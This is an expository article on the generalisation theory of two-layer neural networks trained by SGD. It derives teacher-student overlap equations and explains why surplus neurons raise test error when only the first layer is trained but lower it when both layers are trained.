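# Why wider two-layer networks can generalise better under SGD: redundant neurons and the infinite-width mean-field limit

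## Two-layer networks, SGD and what it means to add neurons

In a two-layer neural network, each hidden neuron takes a weighted sum of the input's components and applies a fixed function to it. The network's prediction is a weighted sum of the results, and its width is the number of hidden neurons. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, takes one example or a small batch at a time and shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error on that example or batch. Like the much larger deep networks in commercial use, a two-layer network with far more neurons than its task needs often predicts new data as well as a smaller one, and sometimes better.

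Classical statistics gives reasons to expect wider networks to generalise worse. Its guarantees depend on how flexible a family of models is. A standard measure of flexibility is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can split into two classes in every possible way. Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, proved that for networks with piecewise linear neurons the VC dimension is at most of order $WL\log W$, where $W$ is the number of weights and $L$ the number of layers. A two-layer network with $d$ inputs and $K$ hidden neurons has roughly $Kd$ weights, so doubling the width slightly more than doubles the bound and increases the number of examples needed for the guarantee. Textbooks describe a similar trade-off between bias and variance.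 A small model errs because it cannot express the target (bias), and a large one because it fits chance features of its training sample (variance), so test error follows a U-shaped curve as model size grows.

An upper bound on the error can rise while the error itself falls, but a rising bound cannot explain the fall. *Exploring Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) makes this complaint about parameter counts. In *Towards Understanding the Role of Over-Parametrization in Generalization of Neural Networks* (2018), Neyshabur, Li and colleagues evaluated several existing bounds on trained two-layer networks and found that they grew with width while the test error dropped. Arora, Du and colleagues proved a bound that does not depend on width in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Optimization and Generalization for Overparameterized Two-Layer Neural Networks* (2019). Even so, *There Will Be a Scientific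 Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), by fourteen theorists, still describes neural networks as generalising better than the classical approaches can account for.

*Overfitting in Neural Nets*, by Caruana, Lawrence and Giles, traces the first report of this mismatch to Martin and Pittman, who in 1991 found "only marginal and inconsistent indications" that limiting a network's capacity helped it recognise hand-printed characters. A year later, in their landmark account of the bias-variance trade-off in neural networks, Geman and colleagues claimed that variance grows with the number of hidden neurons. According to *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), their own experiments did not support this claim. Caruana and his co-authors then trained networks with 2 to 800 hidden neurons on seven tasks, using small training sets and early stopping. Oversized networks did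 worse than smaller ones on only three tasks, and only slightly.

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro revived the question in *In Search of the Real Inductive Bias* (2014). They trained two-layer networks on shrunken images from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs), with no explicit penalty on the weights. On MNIST, 32 hidden neurons were enough to fit all 50,000 training images without error, yet test error kept falling as the networks got wider. With 100 pixels and 10 classes, the weights outnumber the training images from about 455 neurons on, and test error did not rise there either.

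The training method seems to matter as much as the network's size. *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) compares SGD with a procedure that guesses weights at random and keeps the guesses that fit the training data. On pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, SGD produced better networks as the width grew, while random guessing stopped improving at a fairly small width. An explanation therefore has to follow SGD step by step, which requires a formula for the network.

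### The network and one step of SGD

For an input $x$ with $d$ components, the output is

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K} v_k\, g(\lambda_k),\qquad \lambda_k=\frac{w_k\cdot x}{\sqrt d}.$$

Here $w_k$ is neuron $k$'s incoming weight vector, $v_k$ is its output weight in the second layer, and $g$ is the activation function. Dividing by $\sqrt d$ keeps $\lambda_k$ at a moderate size when the input dimension $d$ is large.

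Most of the theory uses one of three activation functions. The error function, $g(z)=\mathrm{erf}(z/\sqrt2)$, is an S-shaped curve from $-1$ to $1$, and theorists like it because the averages they need have closed forms. The rectified linear unit (ReLU), $g(z)=\max(0,z)$, is much more common in practice and harder to analyse. The linear function, $g(z)=z$, is useful as a control. It reduces the whole network to a single weighted sum of the inputs, whatever the width, so adding neurons adds no new functions and any change in test error must come from training.

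Suppose the example's label is $y$, and write $\Delta=f(x)-y$ for the error. The squared loss on this example is $\tfrac12\Delta^2$. Differentiating it with respect to each weight gives the SGD step, here in the form that Goldt, Advani and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamics of stochastic gradient descent for two-layer neural networks*, use:

$$w_k\leftarrow w_k-\frac{\eta}{\sqrt d}\,v_k\,g'(\lambda_k)\,\Delta\,x,\qquad v_k\leftarrow v_k-\frac{\eta}{d}\,g(\lambda_k)\,\Delta.$$

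The learning rate $\eta$ sets the step size and may differ between the two layers. The factor $1/d$ in the second rule slows the output weights, so both layers need on the order of $d$ examples to change appreciably. Physicists call the network a committee network when every $v_k$ is held fixed, usually at 1, and only the first rule is applied.

The same $\Delta$ appears in every neuron's update, so each neuron's correction depends on what the others already contribute. Two neurons with identical incoming and output weights get identical updates and stay identical, which is one reason training starts from random weights.

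### Teacher and student

To say that a network has too many neurons, one has to know how many would do, and real data do not come with that number. Theorists get around this by letting a second network write the labels. A fixed teacher with $M$ hidden neurons produces

$$y=\sum_{m=1}^{M} v^{\ast}_m\, g(\rho_m)+\sigma\zeta,\qquad \rho_m=\frac{w^{\ast}_m\cdot x}{\sqrt d},$$

where the components of $x$ are independent standard Gaussian numbers, $\zeta$ is another one, and $\sigma$ is the level of label noise. The student is the network with $K$ neurons that SGD trains on these labels. If $K$ exceeds $M$ the student is over-parameterised.

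*What Size Neural Network Gives Optimal Generalization?* (Lawrence, Giles and Tsoi, 1996) reports an early experiment of this kind. The noise-free teacher had 20 inputs and 10 hidden neurons, and the students, with 10 to 50 hidden neurons, were trained on 2,000 of its outputs. Students with 40 neurons had the lowest test error averaged over ten runs, although 10 neurons are enough to copy the teacher exactly. However, no student reached zero training error, so the wider ones may have been easier to train. Lawrence and colleagues recognised this, and would have expected larger students to do worse if the 10-neuron students had reached zero training error. With 20,000 examples, the wider students' advantage also shrank when they compared the best runs instead of the averages.

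In a 2014 experiment that falls between this and real data, Neyshabur and colleagues trained a very small network (4 hidden neurons for MNIST, 16 for CIFAR-10), replaced every label with that network's prediction, and trained wider networks on 2,000 of the relabelled images. Test error kept falling as width increased beyond the point where training error reached zero, even with five percent of the labels randomised. So the improvement does not depend on the target being too complicated for a small network.

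*Mesoscopic learning dynamics of extensive-width neural networks* (2026) still uses this set-up, with a two-layer teacher, a student with fixed output weights and one fresh Gaussian example per step.

Comparing $K$ with $M$ shows whether a student has more neurons than it needs, which the more familiar comparison of parameters with examples can miss. The 40-neuron student from 1996 had 881 parameters and 2,000 examples, so the familiar test does not class it as over-parameterised, even though it had four times the neurons it needed. The 10-neuron student was exactly the right size, but with 221 parameters it counts as over-parameterised on a smaller training set of 200 examples. If fresh examples keep arriving, the ratio of parameters to examples tends to zero for every width and becomes meaningless. Goldt and colleagues call the comparison with the teacher cleaner for their setting, and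 *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) divides its cases the same way. At $K=M$ the student can represent exactly the functions the teacher's family can, and at $K>M$ it can represent more.

The measure $K-M$ counts surplus neurons correctly only if no network smaller than the teacher computes the same function. One linear neuron can match a linear teacher of any width, so a linear student with $K=M$ already has $M-1$ surplus neurons.

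### Test error and overlaps

The test error is the average squared difference between the student's output and the teacher's noise-free output $f^{\ast}$ on new inputs:

$$E=\big\langle (f(x)-f^{\ast}(x))^2\big\rangle .$$

A perfect student has $E = 0$, however noisy its training labels were. Measuring the error against noisy labels would add $\sigma^2$. Goldt and colleagues include a factor of one half in their definition, so their values are half of $E$.

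A student with a thousand inputs has thousands of weights, but $E$ depends on far fewer numbers. The input enters only through the sums $\lambda_k$ and $\rho_m$. With Gaussian inputs these sums are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, and their covariances settle everything else about them. The covariances are the overlaps:

$$Q_{ik}=\frac{w_i\cdot w_k}{d},\qquad R_{im}=\frac{w_i\cdot w^{\ast}_m}{d},\qquad T_{mn}=\frac{w^{\ast}_m\cdot w^{\ast}_n}{d}.$$

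$Q$ compares student neurons with each other, $R$ compares student neurons with teacher neurons, and $T$ compares teacher neurons with each other. For the error-function activation, with the shorthand $A(c;a,b)=\arcsin\big(c/\sqrt{(1+a)(1+b)}\big)$,

$$E=\frac{2}{\pi}\Big[\sum_{i,k}v_iv_k\,A(Q_{ik};Q_{ii},Q_{kk})+\sum_{m,n}v^{\ast}_mv^{\ast}_n\,A(T_{mn};T_{mm},T_{nn})-2\sum_{i,m}v_iv^{\ast}_m\,A(R_{im};Q_{ii},T_{mm})\Big].$$

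A small case makes this concrete. Take $d=4$, teacher neurons $w^{\ast}_1=(2,0,0,0)$ and $w^{\ast}_2=(0,2,0,0)$, student neurons $w_1=(2,0,0,0)$ and $w_2=(1,1,1,1)$, and all output weights equal to 1. Then

$$Q=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0.5&0.5\end{pmatrix},\qquad T=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The top row of $R$ describes a student neuron that coincides with teacher neuron 1, and the bottom row describes one that overlaps equally with both teacher neurons. The terms for the matched pair cancel, which leaves $E=\frac{2}{\pi}\big(2\arcsin\tfrac12-2\arcsin\tfrac14\big)\approx0.345$. If training changes $w_2$ to $(0,2,0,0)$, then $Q$ and $R$ both become the identity matrix and $E$ drops to zero. This pairing of student neurons with teacher neurons is called specialisation.

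If the student has a third neuron, $E$ can stay at zero, because a neuron with zero incoming weights contributes nothing. Whether SGD keeps its contribution at zero when the labels are noisy depends on how the overlaps change during training, and the overlaps follow their own equations.

### What "does width help?" can mean

In one-pass SGD, every step uses a fresh example. The student therefore cannot memorise the noise in a particular label, and its error on each example before the update is an unbiased estimate of its test error. The current weights are also independent of the incoming input, which is why the Gaussian averages above apply at every step. When SGD instead cycles through a fixed set of $n$ examples, a wide student can fit the noise in those $n$ labels, and its training error can fall below its test error. The MNIST results come from reused data, and the classical bounds concern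 this same gap between training and test error. The exact theory mostly covers one-pass training, so results from one setting do not automatically carry over to the other.

Even with the training procedure fixed, the question of whether adding neurons helps can be read in several ways. The easiest version to analyse holds the learning rate fixed, widens the student, and compares the errors at which training settles. Goldt and colleagues found that this error rises with width for committee networks but falls for error-function networks with both layers trained. The comparison is not quite fair, because widening a network can also change its effective step size. Every neuron's update uses the same $\Delta$, so one first-layer step changes the output by an amount roughly proportional to $\eta\sum_k v_k^2$, which is the effective step size. Doubling the width of a committee network therefore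 doubles its effective step size.

One can instead give each width its best learning rate, but this comparison only makes sense if the number of examples is limited. As Lawrence and colleagues note, Saad and Solla had shown that a suitably shrinking learning rate eventually removes the effect of label noise, which leaves little to compare. Goldt and colleagues tried $\eta=1/K$, which keeps a committee network's effective step size constant but may not be the best choice. The error still rose with width before levelling off.

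Practitioners mostly have a fixed amount of data and want the lowest error they can get from it. In one-pass training they must stop after $n$ steps, so the speed of learning matters as well as the final error. When examples are reused, memorisation and the number of passes matter too (the 1996 student networks were trained with 500,000 updates on 2,000 examples, or 250 visits to each). The effect of width can reverse between fresh data and a fixed training set. Goldt and colleagues found that the same committee networks that got worse with width on fresh data had their lowest error at some $K$ larger than $M$ when the training set was small enough.

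### How the output scales with width

The formula for $f$ adds up the neurons' responses without scaling them. Many papers divide the sum by $K$ or $\sqrt K$. The divisor is just a constant at any fixed width, but it matters a great deal as $K$ grows, so a claim about "very wide networks" is hard to interpret unless it states the scaling. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) contrasts the two divided versions, which have different infinite-width limits. *Towards a General Theory of Infinite-Width Limits of Neural Classifiers* (2020) finds no such limit for the usual unscaled network. The exact theory for the plain sum keeps $K$ finite and lets the input dimension grow instead.

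| Output of the network | Factor on each neuron at $K=100$ | Theory for large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 1 | Overlap equations ($K$ finite, $d$ large) |
| Sum divided by $K$ | 0.01 | Mean-field limit |
| Sum divided by $\sqrt K$ | 0.1 | Kernel limit |

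## Training only the first layer: extra neurons raise the test error

In a committee network, the output weights stay at 1 and SGD changes only the incoming weights. With a constant learning rate and noisy labels, extra neurons raise the student's test error, and theorists can calculate the increase. The test error depends only on the overlaps $Q$, $R$ and $T$, and $T$ never changes, so the calculation starts with how one SGD step changes $Q$ and $R$.

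### From single steps to differential equations

Take the inner product of the first-layer update with a teacher neuron's weights $w^{\ast}_m$ and divide by $d$. Since $w^{\ast}_m\cdot x/\sqrt d=\rho_m$, this gives

$$R_{im}\leftarrow R_{im}-\frac{\eta}{d}\,\Delta\, g'(\lambda_i)\,\rho_m .$$

Both of the vectors in $Q_{ik}$ move, so the product of their two movements appears as well:

$$Q_{ik}\leftarrow Q_{ik}-\frac{\eta}{d}\,\Delta\,\big[g'(\lambda_i)\lambda_k+g'(\lambda_k)\lambda_i\big]+\frac{\eta^2}{d}\,\Delta^2\, g'(\lambda_i)g'(\lambda_k)\,\frac{|x|^2}{d}.$$

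When $d$ is large, $|x|^2/d$ is close to 1. A single step changes each overlap by only about $1/d$, so SGD processes many examples before the overlaps move noticeably, and the random differences between examples average out. A natural measure of time is therefore $t$, the number of steps divided by $d$.

Now write $\Delta=\delta-\sigma\zeta$, where $\delta=f(x)-f^{\ast}(x)$ is the student's true error on the example and $\sigma\zeta$ is the label noise. The noise has mean zero and is independent of the input, so it survives the averaging only where it appears squared:

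$$\frac{dR_{im}}{dt}=-\eta\,\big\langle \delta\, g'(\lambda_i)\rho_m\big\rangle,$$

$$\frac{dQ_{ik}}{dt}=-\eta\,\big\langle \delta\,[g'(\lambda_i)\lambda_k+g'(\lambda_k)\lambda_i]\big\rangle+\eta^2\big\langle(\delta^2+\sigma^2)\,g'(\lambda_i)g'(\lambda_k)\big\rangle .$$

The terms linear in $\eta$ describe gradient descent on the test error, and they vanish once the student is perfect. The $\eta^2$ term arises because each step follows the gradient of one example instead of the average gradient. Its $\sigma^2$ part remains even when the student is perfect, so noisy labels keep lengthening the weight vectors.

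These equations are closed, meaning that the overlaps alone determine their right-hand sides. As with the test error, each average over Gaussian inputs is a function of $Q$, $R$ and $T$. For the error-function activation these functions are explicit. For example,

$$\langle g'(\lambda_i)g'(\lambda_k)\rangle=\frac{2}{\pi}\,\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+Q_{ii})(1+Q_{kk})-Q_{ik}^2}} .$$

Biehl and Schwarze derived deterministic equations of this kind in *Learning by on-line gradient descent* (1995), starting with a single neuron that learns from another. Saad and Solla used them in *Dynamics of On-Line Gradient Descent Learning for Multilayer Neural Networks* for committee networks with any number of student and teacher neurons.

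### The proof, and what it covers

Both pairs of physicists assumed that the fluctuations disappear as $d$ grows. Goldt and colleagues proved it, including for networks that also train their second layer. For any fixed time horizon $t_{\max}$, the expected distance between the overlaps in an SGD run and the solution of the differential equations is at most $C/\sqrt d$ at every step up to $t_{\max}d$, where $C$ depends on $t_{\max}$ but not on $d$.

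In one step, the average change of an overlap matches the differential equation up to an error of order $d^{-3/2}$, and the variance of that change is at most of order $d^{-2}$. Over $t_{\max}d$ steps, the errors add up to order $1/\sqrt d$ and the variances to at most order $1/d$, which corresponds to a typical deviation of at most order $1/\sqrt d$. The theorem follows from these two estimates by comparison with an intermediate random process.

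The theorem assumes independent Gaussian inputs and label noise, fixed and bounded initial overlaps, and values of $K$, $M$, $\sigma$ and the learning rates that stay finite as $d$ grows. The activation function must be bounded, with bounded first and second derivatives. The error function meets these conditions, but ReLU and the linear function are unbounded, and ReLU also has a kink. The theorem doesn't cover infinitely long training, because $C$ may grow with the training time. Claims about the final error therefore also require finding the fixed points of the equations and checking in simulations that SGD reaches them. In Goldt and colleagues' simulations with $M=4$ and $\eta=0.2$, single SGD runs already followed the predicted curves closely at $d=784$.

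### The plateau and specialisation

As a committee network learns, its test error drops quickly at first, then hardly changes for a long time, then drops again.

Saad and Solla explained the pause with a student and teacher of three neurons each, noise-free labels and $\eta=0.1$. The student's neurons soon become nearly indistinguishable. If one ignores the $\eta^2$ term, all the entries of $Q$, including the diagonal ones, settle at $1/(2K-1)=0.2$, and all the entries of $R$ at $1/\sqrt{K(2K-1)}\approx0.26$. Vectors whose overlaps with each other equal their own squared lengths must coincide, so the student now consists of three copies of one neuron, which points along the sum of the three teacher neurons. On this plateau half the test error, $\tfrac12E$, is 0.0203. (All the papers on committee networks discussed here use $\tfrac12E$, and the error values below follow them.)

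The symmetric state is unstable. Suppose that one student neuron's overlap with one teacher neuron is slightly too large, by $r$, and its overlaps with the other $K-1$ teacher neurons are too small by $r/(K-1)$. If the other student neurons deviate in the same way, each towards a different teacher neuron, the deviation grows exponentially. To first order it leaves the test error unchanged, which is why the learning curve looks flat while the neurons are already separating. The deviation grows by a factor of $e$ in a time $\tau/\eta$, with

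$$\tau=\frac{\pi}{2K}\,(2K-1)^{1/2}(2K+1)^{3/2}.$$

This period is about 22 for $K=3$ and approaches $2\pi K$ for large $K$. Saad and Solla started their equations from overlaps below $10^{-12}$, and a deviation of that size takes about 28 periods to reach order one, or roughly $6{,}000\,d$ examples at $\eta=0.1$. Random starting weights in a real network overlap by about $1/\sqrt d$, so for $d=784$ the deviation takes only three or four periods to reach order one.

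The plateau ends when the student's neurons specialise. Which student neuron pairs with which teacher neuron depends on the starting weights. If the teacher's neurons differ in strength, the student learns them one at a time, from strongest to weakest. With noise-free labels and $K=M$, the error then decays exponentially to zero if the learning rate is below about $\sqrt3\,\pi/K$.

Saad and Solla report in *Learning with Noise and Regularizers in Multilayer Neural Networks* that a little label noise shortens the plateau, because it helps the student's neurons become different from one another, but a lot of noise lengthens it.

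The plateau also appears without SGD and with ReLU neurons instead of S-shaped ones. *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine* (Afanah and Rosenow, 2025) studies ReLU committees in statistical equilibrium on noise-free data, varying the amount of data instead of the training time. When the teacher had far fewer neurons than inputs, students narrower than the teacher, as wide as it and wider than it all went from an unspecialised to a specialised state at about the same amount of data per weight. Wider students had a lower plateau. But the calculation averages the output over neurons and fixes the length of every weight vector, so it does not predict where SGD ends up in the plain committee.

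### What the surplus neurons do to the final error

A student with $K>M$ has $L=K-M$ neurons left over after specialisation. With noise-free labels, these neurons don't raise the final error, which tends to zero for every $K\ge M$. With noisy labels, SGD settles near the perfect student but doesn't reach it.

To find the remaining error, Goldt and colleagues had to deal with $K^2+KM$ coupled equations. After specialisation all the matched neurons behave alike, and so do all the surplus ones, so eight numbers are enough to describe $Q$ and $R$ at any width. They expanded the eight resulting equations around the perfect student to first order in $\sigma^2$ and solved for the resting point. The full formula fills more than two pages, but for small learning rates it reduces to

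$$\tfrac12E\approx\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2\pi}\Big(L+\frac{M}{\sqrt3}\Big).$$

At $L=0$ this agrees with the final error that Saad and Solla had found earlier for students of the teacher's size.

The $L$ term can be derived by hand. Suppose $M$ student neurons match the teacher exactly and one surplus neuron has a small squared length $q=Q_{ii}$. Near zero the error-function activation is almost a straight line of slope $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, so the student's error is $\delta\approx\sqrt{2/\pi}\,\lambda$, where $\lambda$ is the surplus neuron's weighted input. Leaving out the small $\eta^2\delta^2$ part, the equation for $Q_{ii}$ becomes

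$$\frac{dq}{dt}\approx-\frac{4\eta}{\pi}\,q+\frac{2}{\pi}\,\eta^2\sigma^2 .$$

SGD pulls the neuron's weights towards zero, while label noise keeps pushing them away in random directions. The two effects balance at $q=\eta\sigma^2/2$. Half the test error is then $q/\pi=\eta\sigma^2/2\pi$, exactly the amount one surplus neuron adds in the formula. The weights have the correct mean, zero, but their variance still adds to the test error.

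A specialised neuron fluctuates around its teacher neuron in the same way, but adds less error. Either kind of neuron adds an error of $\eta\sigma^2/4$ times the average of $g'(\lambda)^2$, the squared slope of the activation function. That average is $2/\pi$ for a redundant neuron, whose weights are zero, and $2/(\pi\sqrt3)$ for a specialised neuron, whose weight vector has unit length. The specialised neuron's average is smaller because its input often falls on the flat ends of the S-shaped activation function, where a noisy label barely changes its weights. A redundant neuron therefore adds $\sqrt3$, or about 1.7, times as much error as a specialised one.

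With $\eta=0.05$, $\sigma=0.01$ and $M=2$, the prefactor is $7.96\times10^{-7}$. A student the same size as the teacher has $\tfrac12E\approx9.2\times10^{-7}$. Adding three extra neurons raises this to $3.3\times10^{-6}$, about 3.6 times as much.

At the settings above, extra neurons add very little test error, and having too few neurons is much worse. For students narrower than their teacher, Saad and Solla derived an approximate final error that is proportional to the number of missing neurons, even without noise. By their formula, a three-neuron student of a four-neuron teacher ends with an error of about 0.017, roughly 20,000 times what one surplus neuron adds. When the noise and the learning rate are this low, someone who does not know $M$ is therefore better off choosing too many neurons than too few.

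Goldt and colleagues compared the full formula with single SGD runs at $d=784$, for teachers of 4 and 8 neurons and up to 15 surplus neurons, and found excellent agreement. At larger learning rates the error grows faster than linearly with $L$ and eventually diverges. For $K=M$ the divergence comes at

$$\eta=\frac{\sqrt3\,\pi}{M+3/\sqrt5-1},$$

which is about 2.3 for two neurons and 0.33 for sixteen. This is also the largest learning rate at which a student without label noise is guaranteed to converge exponentially.

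The trained weights support this explanation. *Generalisation dynamics of online learning in over-parameterised neural networks* (Goldt, Advani and colleagues, 2019), an earlier paper on first-layer training, includes the final overlaps for a two-neuron teacher. In a three-neuron student, two neurons each copied a teacher neuron and the weights of the third went to zero. In a five-neuron student, some neurons ended up with exactly opposite weights. The error function is odd, so the outputs of such a pair cancel and together they act like a neuron with zero weights.

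The same paper attributes specialisation to the $\eta^2$ terms, but that cannot be right in general, because Saad and Solla derived the escape from the plateau after dropping those terms. The $\eta^2$ terms do explain why runs with different noise levels looked alike until they left the plateau, since the noise enters only through these terms and takes time to build up.

### ReLU students and other checks

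S-shaped neurons have a limited output range, which makes it hard for five of them to reproduce the sum of two unless three are switched off. By contrast, two ReLU neurons with weights half as large as a teacher neuron's add up to exactly that teacher neuron, so a wide ReLU student could in principle use its surplus neurons.

The full calculation is harder for ReLU networks, so Goldt and colleagues simulated them with $d=784$ and found that surplus neurons still raised the error. The final error grew in proportion to $\eta$ and to $\sigma^2$ with $M=2$ and $K=6$, and in proportion to $L$ with teachers of 4 and 16 neurons. None of the student's neurons switched off, and each kept some overlap with the teacher. They also tested whether several ReLU neurons could copy a single teacher neuron and average out the noise, and found that this arrangement is not a stable fixed point of SGD in a committee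 network.

Goldt and colleagues then tested whether weight decay would stop the error from rising with width. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step and is a standard remedy for networks with too many parameters. For error-function students of a four-neuron teacher, with $\eta=0.1$ and $\sigma=0.01$, stronger decay only increased the final error, and they found no setting in which it helped an over-parameterised student. Saad and Solla had also found no benefit, with noisy labels or with redundant neurons. They suspected this was because one-pass training has no fixed training set to overfit. Weight decay also prolongs the plateau, and above a certain strength the student never leaves it.

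Mini-batches, which average the gradient over several examples before each step, lowered the error. Goldt and colleagues tried batches of 1 to 20,000 examples with $d=500$, $M=4$, $\eta=0.2$ and $\sigma=0.1$, for both error-function and ReLU students. The gains stopped at around 100 examples per batch, and the student with $K=M$ did best at every batch size. For the same number of steps, a batch size of 100 uses 100 times as much fresh data as single-example steps.

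The theory assumes Gaussian inputs, which are unlike real data, so another experiment used MNIST images instead, with labels still produced by a random four-neuron teacher. The test error rose with width, just as it did on a Gaussian data set of the same size. This supports the assumption about the inputs, but the experiment did not test labels from a real task.

### How much of the rise comes from the step size

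Holding a committee network's effective step size, $\eta K$, constant shows how much of the rise is due to it. Substituting $1/K$ for $\eta$ in the small-learning-rate formula gives

$$\tfrac12E\approx\frac{\sigma^2}{2\pi}\Big(1-0.42\,\frac{M}{K}\Big),$$

which rises by a factor of $\sqrt3$ between $K=M$ and very large $K$ and then stops. The formula is only a rough guide here, because its higher-order terms depend on $\eta K$, which is no longer small. The full formula has the same shape, however, and Goldt and colleagues found that the error levels off at the same value for teachers of 2, 4 and 16 neurons. Most of the unlimited growth at a fixed learning rate is therefore a step-size effect. The part that remains reflects the higher cost of a useless neuron.

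Another way to remove the noise is to shrink the learning rate during training. Saad and Solla recommend keeping the rate large and constant until specialisation begins, because small rates prolong the plateau, and then reducing it. In their tests with $K=M=3$, the error fell fastest when the rate shrank as one over the square root of the time since the reduction began. Either remedy slows learning and so requires more fresh examples.

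These results refute one proposed explanation of why large networks generalise well, that SGD by itself regularises a network of any size. With the same algorithm and task, giving the student neurons it does not need raises its final error. The counterexample depends on noisy labels, a learning rate that does not shrink, and fixed output weights. A committee student cannot reduce the output weight of a surplus neuron, nor can it share one teacher neuron among several S-shaped copies, because each copy would contribute at full strength. Richert, Worschech and Rosenow (2021), *Soft Mode in the Dynamics of Over-realizable On-line Learning*, showed that scaling down each neuron's fixed contribution as the student widens is enough to put all the neurons to use.

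## Training both layers: several neurons copy one feature and the error falls

In a committee network, surplus neurons only add noise. Once SGD also trains the output weights, several student neurons can together reproduce the output of one teacher neuron. Goldt and colleagues found that, in error-function networks, the final test error then falls rather than rises as the student gets wider. Training the second layer looks like a minor change, because it adds only $K$ parameters to a student that has too many, and a committee network can already express its teacher without them.

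### The experiment and the denoising solution

The overlap equations need two changes. Each $g'(\lambda_i)$ picks up a factor $v_i$, because a neuron's first-layer update is proportional to its output weight. The output weights also get an equation of their own:

$$\frac{dv_i}{dt}=-\eta\,\langle\delta\,g(\lambda_i)\rangle .$$

This equation has no $\eta^2$ term because one step moves an output weight by only about $\eta/d$. The random parts of $d$ steps add up to about $\eta/\sqrt d$, which goes to zero as $d$ grows. Label noise therefore directly affects the incoming weights but not the output weights.

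The main experiment used a teacher with $M=2$ neurons, both with output weight $v^{\ast}=4$, and students with one to six neurons. The other settings were $d=500$, $\eta=0.05$ and $\sigma=0.01$. Students with more than two neurons ended with lower errors than the two-neuron student. Across their experiments, Goldt and colleagues also found that training both layers gave lower errors than fixing the student's output weights at $v^{\ast}$.

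In the five-neuron student, no neuron switched off. Two copied the first teacher neuron, with overlaps of about 0.85, and the other three copied the second. Within each group the output weights added up to roughly 4, the teacher's value. Goldt and colleagues call this arrangement the denoising solution. They compare it to the solutions found at infinite width, where a distribution describes the neurons' weights. Here that distribution would have a few peaks.

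To calculate the final error, they assumed that $K$ is a multiple of $M$ and that every teacher neuron has the same number of copies. Four numbers then describe all the overlaps, and an expansion to first order in $\sigma^2$ gives the resting point. The general formula is too long to print, but for one teacher neuron and a small learning rate it becomes

$$\tfrac12E\approx\frac{\eta\,(\sigma v^{\ast})^2}{2\sqrt3\,\pi K}.$$

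The full formula agreed closely with numerical solutions of the overlap equations from random starting points. The solutions covered teachers with one, two and three neurons and students up to three times as wide, with $\eta=0.2$ and $v^{\ast}=2$.

For $\eta=0.05$, $\sigma=0.01$ and $v^{\ast}=1$, a student with one neuron ends at $\tfrac12E\approx4.6\times10^{-7}$ and a student with five neurons at $9.2\times10^{-8}$. A five-neuron committee network with the same teacher, noise and learning rate ends at $3.6\times10^{-6}$, about 40 times the value for the five-neuron student that trains both layers.

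### Do the copies average out the noise?

Goldt and colleagues explain the fall as averaging. Each copy is an estimate of the teacher neuron, and the student's output is a weighted average of the estimates. Suppose that $K$ estimates have errors of variance $s^2$, and that any two of the errors have correlation $c$. The error of their average then has variance

$$s^2\,\frac{1+(K-1)\,c}{K}.$$

With independent errors ($c=0$) this equals $s^2/K$, which has the right dependence on width. With $c=1$ it equals $s^2$, and averaging gains nothing.

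In one-pass SGD the copies' errors are strongly correlated, because every copy receives the same input and the same noisy label at each step. Copies with matching weights get the same updates and so accumulate the same errors.

The calculation behind the $1/K$ formula assumes $c=1$. In their supplement, Goldt and colleagues set the overlap between two copies equal to each copy's overlap with itself, which is possible only if the copies are identical. Identical neurons can't average out each other's errors, but the formula still has the factor $1/K$ and matches the full equations, so something other than averaging must make the error fall.

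Direct measurements also show that copies share their errors. Mori and Mignacco (2025), in *Analytic theory of dropout regularization*, studied a committee network with two student neurons and one teacher neuron, with $\eta=1$ and $\sigma=0.3$. They split each student neuron's weights into a part along the teacher neuron and a remainder, which is error. Under ordinary training the two remainders were strongly correlated, which Mori and Mignacco attribute to training on the same examples. They then added dropout, which randomly switches neurons off during training, so the two neurons learned from partly different examples. With each neuron active 68 percent of the time, both the correlation and the test error fell, even though the neurons were less well aligned with the teacher. Averaging copies can therefore reduce the error, but only if something such as dropout makes their errors differ.

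The same paper contains a hint about the real cause. Early in training, dropout does not help if the learning rate is also optimised, and for a one-neuron teacher the optimal rate is $1/\big(2K(\sigma^2+\tfrac13)\big)$, which is proportional to $1/K$.

An older paper, *Online Learning with Ensembles* (Urbanczik, 1999), analysed large groups of perceptrons (single-neuron classifiers) that are trained on the same examples in the same order and then vote. With the standard learning rule, the group's error was eventually lower than a single perceptron's by a factor of $\sqrt2$. But for every learning rule, Urbanczik constructed a modified rule that lets one perceptron do as well as the whole group. The proof extends to networks in which each neuron receives a separate part of the input, but not to the fully connected networks discussed here. Urbanczik's perceptrons also learn separately, whereas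 the neurons of a student share one error signal. Still, the result also suggests looking at how a group of copies changes the learning rule.

### The effective step size in a linear network

The mechanism is easiest to see in a linear network whose output weights are fixed at any values. The following derivation needs only the update rule from Goldt and colleagues, though it does not appear in their paper.

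A linear student computes $f(x)=u\cdot x/\sqrt d$, with $u=\sum_k v_kw_k$. One step changes $w_k$ by $-(\eta/\sqrt d)\,v_k\Delta x$. Multiplying each change by $v_k$ and adding them up gives the change in $u$:

$$u\leftarrow u-\frac{\eta S}{\sqrt d}\,\Delta\,x,\qquad S=\sum_{k=1}^{K}v_k^2 .$$

This is the update rule of a single linear neuron with output weight 1 and learning rate $\eta S$, the effective step size. The width affects the update only through $S$.

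Let $u^{\ast}$ be the teacher's version of $u$, and let $q=|u-u^{\ast}|^2/d$ be the squared weight error, which for a linear network is also the test error $E$. Squaring the update and averaging over inputs and noise, as in the derivation of the equation for $Q$, gives

$$\frac{dq}{dt}=-2\eta S\,q+\eta^2S^2\,(q+\sigma^2).$$

The pull towards the teacher is proportional to $\eta S$, while the noise from following single examples is proportional to its square. Larger steps therefore strengthen the noise more than the pull. The two terms balance at

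$$\tfrac12E=\frac{\eta S\sigma^2}{4-2\eta S}.$$

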